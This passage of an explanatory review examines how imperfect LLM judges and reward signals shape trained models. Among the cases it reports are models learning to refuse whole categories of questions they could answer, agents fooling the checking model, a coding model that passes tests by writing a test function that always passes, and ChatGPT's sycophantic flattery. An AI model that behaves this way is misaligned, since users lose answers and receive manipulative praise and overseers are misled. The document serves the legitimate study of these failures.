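With this pair of judges, only the two changes together beat the better single judge. With Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping disputed answers helped by itself, raising the score from 30.7% to 34.7%. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, but the combined method still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, the combined method scored 41.2% and the best single judge scored 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

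Dropping answers leaves less data to train on. The best setting dropped about 5% of answers in medicine and 24% in science, where the judges disagreed more. On a subset of HealthBench, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 31.4% with nothing dropped, 27.3% with 2% dropped, 33.0% with 5% dropped and 25.1% with 14% dropped. The lower score at 2% is hard to explain if dropping 5% helps. The error margins on HealthBench cover differences between prompts but not between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance, as may part of the 2.5-point gain over the best single judge.

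The method also discards answers on which the judges disagree, where a second opinion may matter most. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could remove an answer because one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. They add that an ensemble does not eliminate biases that all its judges share. If both judges add half a point for a confident tone, their average is also half a point too high, and the filter keeps the answer because they agree. A second judge would also fail to correct one that rejects correct answers about the capitals of former states if it had the same doubt.

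Shared biases can also undermine the check after training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which agents were trained with judges that reason before they score. The agents learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger model used to check the results, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Researchers can try to correct a known bias directly, and they usually target length. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of answers from Liu and colleagues' agent that reached a 4,000-character limit on a test subset rose from 4% before training to 97% after it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty reduced that share from 43% to 0.2% without lowering the HealthBench score.

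Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that such a correction can push the agent towards a different bias. They trained a small Llama model with an ordinary reward model instead of a rubric judge, though their theory covers rubric scores as well. The corrected reward was

R′ = R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the agent's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

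Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressions of doubt make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. This is plausible but may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room for working out the facts, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The usual tests of a corrected reward can miss this problem because they score a fixed set of existing answers, and training leads the agent to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test is sufficient, even one that uses the true quality of every answer. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward, correction and test data, and therefore identical test results. The cases differ only in the model that training starts from. After training, the correction succeeds in one case and succeeds with a side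 effect in another. In the other two, it shifts the agent to a new bias or removes something useful.

They also reviewed 30 published papers on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. The same doubt applies to judges trained to ignore particular features, such as the one Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained in *FairJudge* to disregard answer order, length and format.

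Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two different starting models, then measuring correctness together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Even then, the agent may have moved to a bias that nobody measured.

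## What a trained model inherits from its judge's errors

A judge grades answers only during training, but its mistakes matter to later users if the trained model carries them over to questions the judge never graded. Yue and Vance measured this on short factual questions, which have an answer key. They did 814 training runs with the answer key, with language-model judges, and with graders whose mistakes they had placed by hand.

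Two chat models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), were trained to answer a question or say "I don't know". Each run used 750 training questions from one of three public collections (PopQA, TriviaQA and NQ-open) and tested the model on about 750 others. Training lasted 120 steps, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### When answering pays

The reward is 1 for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader accepts an answer with probability p, answering earns on average

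p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so answering pays only if p is above 0.5. This is the chance of acceptance, which can differ from the chance of being right. If the model is right with probability q, and ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the grader's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, then

p = q(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − q)ρ⁺

With a perfect grader, p equals q, and the model learns to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

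The main judges were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each judge is given the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and the answer passes if the judge's probability for "Yes, this is correct" is above a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5 accepted 49% of Llama's wrong answers on PopQA and rejected 13% of its right ones. If those rates applied to every question, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right would pass 57% of the time, so training would encourage guessing, and Llama did learn to answer almost every question.

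Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. They raised each threshold until the judge accepted first as many answers as the answer key did, then half of all answers, and finally about 35%. The table shows the results for Llama with the Qwen judge on PopQA. Reward is the training reward recalculated with the correct verdicts and multiplied by 100. The untrained model scored 80.7, and training with the answer key gave 83.7.

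| Setting | Threshold | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | New questions refused after training | Reward on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 1% | 81.7 |
| As many as the answer key | 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 26% | 81.0 |
| Half of all answers | 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 48% | 74.3 |
| About 35% | 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 61% | 69.0 |

Strictness alone causes part of this harm. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, but the judge at its strictest accepted only 37% of all answers, so it could have accepted at most 0.37/0.83, or about 45%, of the right ones. If the rejections were random, even an answer certain to be correct would fail more often than it passed, and the model would do best never to answer. The model can still gain from answering if it learns which kinds of question have answers the judge tends to accept.

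### Verdicts on single answers stayed behind

When a model trained by a judge gave wrong answers to training questions, that judge accepted them 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The model had mostly memorised individual wrong answers.

This is clearer with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a model could recognise. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36% of its wrong answers to new ones, as expected by chance. Memorisation of accepted answers increased with the number of times the same question was repeated in training.

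Training with a lenient judge still led to more wrong answers on new questions, because the model never learned to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions after training with the Qwen judge at its default threshold, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

Correct verdicts did not carry over much either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The rule took the untrained model's most common answer from 32 samples per question, and abstained on the questions where the fewest samples agreed. It abstained on exactly as many questions as the trained model did, which matters because a model can look more accurate just by answering fewer questions, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) also points out.

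If a grader had taught the model which of its answers to trust, the trained model should beat this rule. Three graders had much better information than the ordinary judges. The model trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. The model graded by the far stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.3 points above it, and the model graded by the Qwen judge with the reference answer in its prompt scored 1.0 point above it, but neither gain was statistically clear.

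The comparison also has to allow for answers that change only because training disturbs the model. Yue and Vance estimated this effect with a grader built from the untrained model's own votes, which contains no outside knowledge. Training with that grader changed 0.8 answers per hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 from right to wrong, a net loss of 0.3. With Sonnet, the figures were 2.0 and 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. Sonnet's knowledge therefore added about 0.8 correct answers per hundred new questions, compared with 0.4 for the answer key and 1.2 for the judge with the reference answer.

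This is not very surprising, because telling a model that Vienna was the capital of Austria-Hungary gives it no information about the capital of Yugoslavia. Training did teach the models to use their own uncertainty, so that a single answer could replace a vote over 32 samples. That saves a lot of computing, but it does not pass on the judge's knowledge.

### Eleven rejected answers and a lost category

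A judge's verdict can carry over to the trained model when it correlates with a feature of the question that the model can recognise. Among the PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct, below the 98% threshold.

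Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama had correctly named 187 of the former capitals. It now refused to name 98% of those, including Rome for the Roman Empire and Belgrade for Yugoslavia, but only 1% of the present-day capitals.

With three other judges at the same strictness, Llama refused 89 to 94% of the former capitals it had known. Across all four judges, the Qwen model refused 53 to 82% of those it had known. Strictness explains some of these refusals. When the graders rejected correct answers at random, and the models abstained equally often overall, Llama refused about 50% of the former capitals and Qwen 19%.

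The break-even point helps explain why Llama learned a nearly absolute rule from a judge that still accepted some correct answers about former states. The Qwen judge accepted 13% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 86% of those about present-day ones. At those rates, abstaining earns more reward than answering for former states but less for present-day ones, so a model that can tell them apart earns the most by always abstaining on former states and always answering on present-day ones. A judge based on OLMo, another open model, accepted 16% and 54%, and Llama again refused 89% of the questions about former states' capitals and only 5% of those about present-day ones. It refused even 62% of the former-state questions for which this judge would have accepted its answer.

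### Changing only twelve verdicts

Judges differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that these few verdicts caused the loss. To test this, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections of right answers onto the training questions and removed the judge from training. They then changed the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states and left the rest of the grader unchanged.

A strict version came from the rejections of a Mistral-based judge, and a lenient one accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. The table shows the share of known former capitals that the models refused afterwards.

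| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader | Llama, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each cell had only two runs with the strict grader and three with the lenient one. But with the lenient grader, refusal rates ranged from 0 to 13% in the three runs with no rejections and from 79 to 100% in the three with all 12 rejected. This is strong evidence that the 12 verdicts caused the refusals in this setting.

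Expected reward may partly explain why four rejections were enough for Llama. If the grader also rejected Llama's answers to the other five questions about former states, it accepted 8 of 17, or 47%, just below the break-even point. This calculation is not in the paper, and it can't be the full explanation, because Yue and Vance found that expected reward alone did not predict how judges' effects would differ.

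Which answers the grader rejects matters more than how many it rejects. In another test, the grader rejected every answer to some kinds of question but no answers about capitals. The models trained with it refused about two thirds of all new questions, but at most 2% of questions about former capitals they had known.

### The model could still give the answers

A model that outputs "I don't know" may have lost the answer or may still be able to produce it. To find out which, Yue and Vance left the model's training unchanged and blocked the first token of each refusal, so that the model had to continue with something else.

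Averaged over the four strict judges, Llama then gave the right capital in 95% of the cases it had refused, and Qwen did so in 90%. Most of these answers matched the models' answers before training. Training with these judges had made the models less willing to answer but left their knowledge of these capitals almost intact.

Such a recovery is not guaranteed. In four runs on NQ-open, Qwen learned to answer "I don't know" to everything, even though it had trained with the answer key. The key matched text too strictly and marked more than a third of the right answers on that collection as wrong. When Yue and Vance blocked the refusals, these models were right only 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

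### Why a vote of five judges failed

A vote cannot correct mistakes that most of the judges share, and these judges shared many of theirs. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three main judges also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases. Yue and Vance added a fifth judge and accepted an answer only if at least three of the five did. This panel was as strict as the strictest single judges, and it rejected 10 of the 12 former-state answers for Llama and 11 for Qwen. After training, Llama refused to name 95% of the former capitals it had known, and Qwen refused to name 85%.

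Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same problem outside training. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine leading models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 when they judged how pairs of sentences relate, which gives 2.18 votes. Five judges with that correlation would be worth 1.95 votes, and no number of judges could exceed 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better figure for ten open models, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

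A more lenient panel might have done better. Yue and Vance calculated that such a panel would have rejected only four of the 12 for Llama and two for Qwen, but they did not train a model with it.

### Why accuracy and abstention rates hid the loss

For every 100 new questions, models trained with the strictest judges declined to answer 25.5 whose answers they had known. Models trained with random rejections declined 26.6 such questions at the same overall rate of abstention. The judges shifted refusals toward particular kinds of question without increasing the total.

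Even under milder settings, a model can stop answering questions it used to get right while its overall results seem to improve. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama's wrong answers fell from 18 to 6 per hundred and its reward hardly changed, so a developer might reasonably choose that model. But it refused to answer for 42% of the former capitals it had known, with a range of 10 to 68% between runs. When the judge's rejections were replaced with equally strict random ones, the model lost about 5%.

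The category was also too small to affect the averages much. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former capital that Llama knew, so losing all of them would lower its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In the lenient test with the 12 verdicts, the models that had lost the category abstained on 6% of new questions, compared with 8% for the models that had kept it.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar case in models trained on their own majority answers. Averaged over three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and 0.7% were newly solved, while the usual measure of accuracy stayed level or rose.

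### Other kinds of question, and the form of answers

Besides losing former capitals, the models learned to refuse many questions of the form "In what country is X?" that they had previously answered correctly. At the strictest setting, the judges had rejected 62% of Llama's confident, correct training answers to such questions. Yue and Vance tested the finished models on 2,569 more PopQA questions. Llama refused 83% of the country questions it had reliably answered correctly before, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. When the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama's extra loss on country questions disappeared, but its loss of former capitals did not.

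To compare errors, Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means none of the effect carried over, and 1 means all of it did.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers with no recognisable pattern | 0.01 |
| Rejected right answers to a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
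| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected most right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The model therefore inherits the errors that follow a pattern it can recognise, whether the grader is too harsh or too generous. Yue and Vance also tested directly whether wrong rejections spread more than wrong acceptances because they are more predictable, and found no clear difference.

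The form of an answer can spread to new questions because a model can use it for any question. When a grader accepted most wrong answers of at least five words, longer answers spread to new questions in all eight runs. The change in form sometimes helped. With the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer NQ-open in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became right, though some of these passed only on a generous reading. In a worse case, a smaller model trained without the penalty for moving away from its starting point answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. A rewarded style later spread in ChatGPT too.

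On other tasks, a pattern in wrong answers may be harder to see. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen models on school maths problems with a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but only 20% of the answers were correct. Judges from other families accepted many of the same errors. The models had apparently learned to write plausible solutions, a more general skill than memorising a wrong capital.

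### Using the model's own vote as the grader

If a trained model inherits the judge's biases but hardly any of the judge's knowledge, a grader without outside knowledge may be safer. Yue and Vance built one from the untrained model's 32 answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, the model was rewarded only for giving that answer; otherwise, it was rewarded only for saying "I don't know." After collecting these 24,000 short answers, they needed neither a judge nor an answer key for training.

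Across six combinations of model and question set, this grader gave an average reward on new questions only 0.2 points below the answer key. The models refused to answer 9 to 11% of the questions about former capitals whose answers they had known, a much smaller loss than with the strict judges. Sonnet as judge still scored 2.0 points higher than the model's own vote, and the judge with reference answers scored 3.1 points higher, so better graders are worth using if they are affordable.

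The method failed where a model was often confident and wrong. When 20 to 25 of Qwen's answers to a TriviaQA question agreed, they were right only 47% of the time, but the grader still rewarded them. The trained model then abstained too rarely and scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs questions with known answers to find the right number, and a hundred of them left a wide range of possible values.

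The vote also carries the model's own uncertainty into training. When Yue and Vance required all 32 answers to agree, Llama stopped giving the correct answer for 59% of the former capitals it had previously gotten right.

Longer training on a model's own agreement can also reinforce its mistakes, as in other self-rewarding loops. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that performance with such rewards rises at first and later falls, and that when it falls depends mainly on the model. In most of the methods they study, the vote comes from the model being trained and changes with it, whereas Yue and Vance fixed the vote before training and trained for only 120 steps. Yue and Vance's good results may not hold for longer runs or for votes that are updated during training.

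Another option is to leave the judge lenient and increase the reward for abstaining. Yue and Vance raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85, so that the model should answer only when its chance of acceptance is above 85%. The former capitals mostly remained, but lenient judges still accepted many wrong answers. With the Qwen judge, the Qwen model abstained half as often as with the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers.

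### How far the results generalise

The paper is a preprint about small models and one task. Its most secure result is that, in this setup, changing a dozen of 750 verdicts could cause a category to switch off even though the model retained knowledge of it. The same pattern appeared in both main models and with several judges. Yue and Vance released their code and data, and they list the predictions that failed, which reduces concern about selective reporting.

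The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Most conditions had only two to six runs, and the researchers wrote the list of former states after noticing the problem in their training data. Sonnet was both a judge and the auditor of disputed answers. However, human annotators agreed with 93% of its audited verdicts, and the researchers repeated the main comparisons without it. In tests with three smaller models, the judges' rejections spread more weakly. The finding that models retained their knowledge also depended on the penalty that kept them close to their starting point. Without it, two Llama runs with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy.

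The option to abstain probably matters a great deal. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the grader for an arithmetic task that had no reward for "I don't know". When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Wrong rejections mostly delayed learning there, because the model could find another acceptable way to give the right answer. In Yue and Vance's task, no rewording of "Rome" was likely to satisfy the judge, and a refusal always earned 0.5. Chat models that can decline a request may face a similar choice, but this is speculative. In a task with open-ended requests, the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate on particular categories, so the researchers did not train a model on it.

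### Looking for a lost category

Yue and Vance recommend a check before training and another after it. Before training, a developer can collect the answers that the untrained model gives most consistently, run them through the judge, and count the rejections by kind of question. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers for this, only a sensible way to group the questions. After training, the developer can count refusals by kind of question as well as overall. Yue and Vance also recommend considering the model's own vote when the goal is only to teach it when to abstain.

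The first check works best for strict judges. At the two strictest settings, it predicted moderately well which kinds of question Llama would refuse most, but it hardly predicted this at all when the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The check also depends on how the questions are grouped. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident, correct training answers about capitals, the lowest share of any kind of question in the comparison, because most of those questions were about familiar countries. A developer who counted all capitals together would have thought them the safest group and missed the questions about former states.

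## Two reward signals that changed ChatGPT's behaviour

The experiments so far mostly used small models, and researchers could measure the evaluators' errors. OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward signal changed the behaviour of ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week in spring 2025. In the first case, the chatbot became much too eager to please, and in the second it kept mentioning goblins. Only OpenAI has the training records, so outsiders can partly test its explanations but not fully confirm them.

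### A reward for answers that users like

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The model first learned to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined several weighted signals. These covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

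On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), mentions a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

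OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

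OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter explanation, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how somebody feels when they read an answer, and it stays positive even if they then open the cafe and lose their savings.

### How harmless changes can add up

An invented example shows how combined changes could have this effect. Suppose the model writes a frank answer and a flattering answer to the question about the cafe. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5, and user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9. A third signal, for a warm tone, scores them 0.5 and 0.7. The reward is the weighted sum

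R = w₁ × primary + w₂ × user feedback + w₃ × warmth

where the weights add up to 1.

| Weights (primary, user feedback, warmth) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.550 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.650 |

The frank answer still gets the higher combined reward when the developer adds only one of the two signals. When the developer adds both, the primary signal's weight falls by half, and the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward even though its primary score is still much lower. A team that tested each signal separately would find nothing wrong, as with misalignment by composition in NetHack.

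The lead of 0.025 may have the same effect as a much larger one, because GRPO, the method used in the rubric experiments, divides by the spread of rewards within each group. In a group containing only these two answers, the flattering one would get an advantage of +1 whatever the size of its lead. OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its algorithm, so the example shows only that this kind of failure is possible.

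### Good ratings and uneasy testers

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small share of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

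The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured thumbs ratings, usage patterns and preferences between answers, and the new reward was also based on thumbs ratings. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in these tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI then decided to release it because of the positive signals from users.

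Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed something that the measurements had not shown. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over these people's judgement.

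Users began complaining as soon as OpenAI released the update. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What the explanation leaves open

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside analysis, accepts that the new signals diluted the old one, but notes that OpenAI disclosed much more about why its tests missed the problem than about how training produced it. It quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who believed the thumbs reward was new and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. It is unclear how new the reward was, because OpenAI's first explanation describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models.

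Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler cause than OpenAI does, saying that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. They also report that the version OpenAI went back to, a March update called GG, was sycophantic too, which the official explanation does not cover. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward arrived only in April, GG's sycophancy must have had another source.

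The problem outlasted the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT acting as an echo chamber for some people throughout the spring and summer, and the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain all of this. Lambert (2025) also describes the episode in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* as "far from just being a training methodology problem".

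### A reward for a nerdy personality

The second case began with a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor passionate about science and philosophy, and OpenAI used a reward signal to train the model in this style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

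OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

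The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation", as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports. OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it:

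(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt asked for playful language, so it might have caused this by itself. To look for another cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

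That figure counts datasets and does not give the size of the advantage. It also does not show whether the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured them for that. Training would have made the goblins more common in either case. OpenAI has not said whether people, a reward model or a language-model judge produced these scores.

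### How the habit spread to other answers

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. During training, however, creature words increased by nearly the same relative proportion in answers without that prompt as in answers with it. OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

Goblin mentions can increase by the same proportion in every personality and still be heavily concentrated in one. Suppose 7.8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of all others mention a goblin. If 2,500 of 100,000 answers are Nerdy, those produce 195 mentions and the rest produce about 98. If training doubles both rates, the totals are 390 and 195, and the Nerdy personality still accounts for two thirds of the mentions.

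The habit can transfer because the same network produces the answers with and without the prompt. A change that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others, where the Nerdy reward did not apply and so never penalised the word. In Yue and Vance's controlled tests, a rewarded form of answer similarly spread to new questions.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the goblin case to study when a habit learned under one system prompt stays limited to that prompt. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate answers that mention goblins. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, and the researchers then tested the model with the others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers with that prompt and 39% with other prompts. For Llama, the figures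 were 60% and 51%.

Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, which influences its answers even when a prompt asks for another one. Training with a prompt close to the default changes that persona, so the habit spreads to other prompts. They measured closeness by comparing the model's average internal activity with each prompt to its average with no system prompt. Habits tended to spread less when the training prompt was further from the default, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

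One of their results fits OpenAI's account less well. After they trained a model with a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds similar to the Nerdy one, the goblin habit mostly didn't spread to other prompts. Goblins were 62 percentage points more common with the mentor prompt than with others.

Earlier training might explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins without a system prompt, then taught it a sycophantic habit with another prompt. The habit spread more widely than it did without the goblin training, and the gap between the training prompt and other prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. ChatGPT's models go through many stages of training, so their habits may spread more easily than those of a model trained once.

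The goblin tests also used imitation, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning. In an experiment with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on coding problems with a "programmer" prompt and a faulty grader. The model could get full marks by writing a test function that always passed. After training, it cheated this way in 50% of answers with the training prompt and in 42 to 55% with three other prompts, including one that prohibited cheating. Cheating on code is very different from a verbal tic, but the experiment supports OpenAI's general point that a behaviour rewarded in one setting may appear in others.

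### From one model's answers to the next model's training

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for further training. If a reward makes goblins more common in those outputs, a model that learns to imitate them starts with a stronger habit.

Even a mild preference can make a habit grow this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and that such answers are 1.5 times as likely as others to be chosen as examples. About 3% of the examples then mention one. If the next model copies that rate and the same selection happens again, the share rises to 4.4%, and after a third round to 6.4%. Removing the reward at that point would stop the growth but leave the share at 6.4%, so the developer also has to clean the examples.

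OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures then fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

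GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not report how much of the increase came from the reused examples and how much from the reward. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full.

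### What outsiders could confirm

Users had noticed the habit in GPT-5.5 before OpenAI explained it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* traces the first reports to people who ran the model through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to AI agents. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that others then found the instruction in Codex. Arena, a site where people compare chat models, confirmed the habit by plotting successive GPT models' use of creature words in its own traffic. Arena had not given the models any instruction against creatures.

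Another outside test seemed to contradict this. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of experiments on five GPT models, with ten attempts per question. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and mentioned no goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The piece took these results as evidence against a training artefact, then conceded the point when OpenAI published its explanation.

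The test was poorly suited to detecting the habit, because it asked for the name of an animal and the habit mainly affected metaphors. Ten attempts are also too few to find something uncommon. If one answer in 100 mentions a goblin, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of ten answers will.

The habit is therefore well established, but the evidence for its cause comes almost entirely from OpenAI's audit. OpenAI does not report a direct test, which would involve training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and comparing how often each version mentions goblins.

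### Early signs and later fixes

| | Sycophancy | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Early evidence | Staff felt uneasy before release | Users and a safety researcher noticed odd language after GPT-5.1's release |
| Why OpenAI did not act on it | Evaluations and user ratings were good | The habit did not look alarming |
| First major fix | Rollback began within four days | OpenAI retired the personality about four months later |
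| Change to the reward | More weight on long-term satisfaction (announced) | Signal removed |

Once OpenAI looked for the goblins, they were easier to trace than flattery, because a program can count a word in millions of answers and compare the rewards for answers with and without it. No such marker identifies flattery. But the goblins took longer to seem worth investigating, because a single mention is harmless or even charming, whereas a single sycophantic answer can be alarming.

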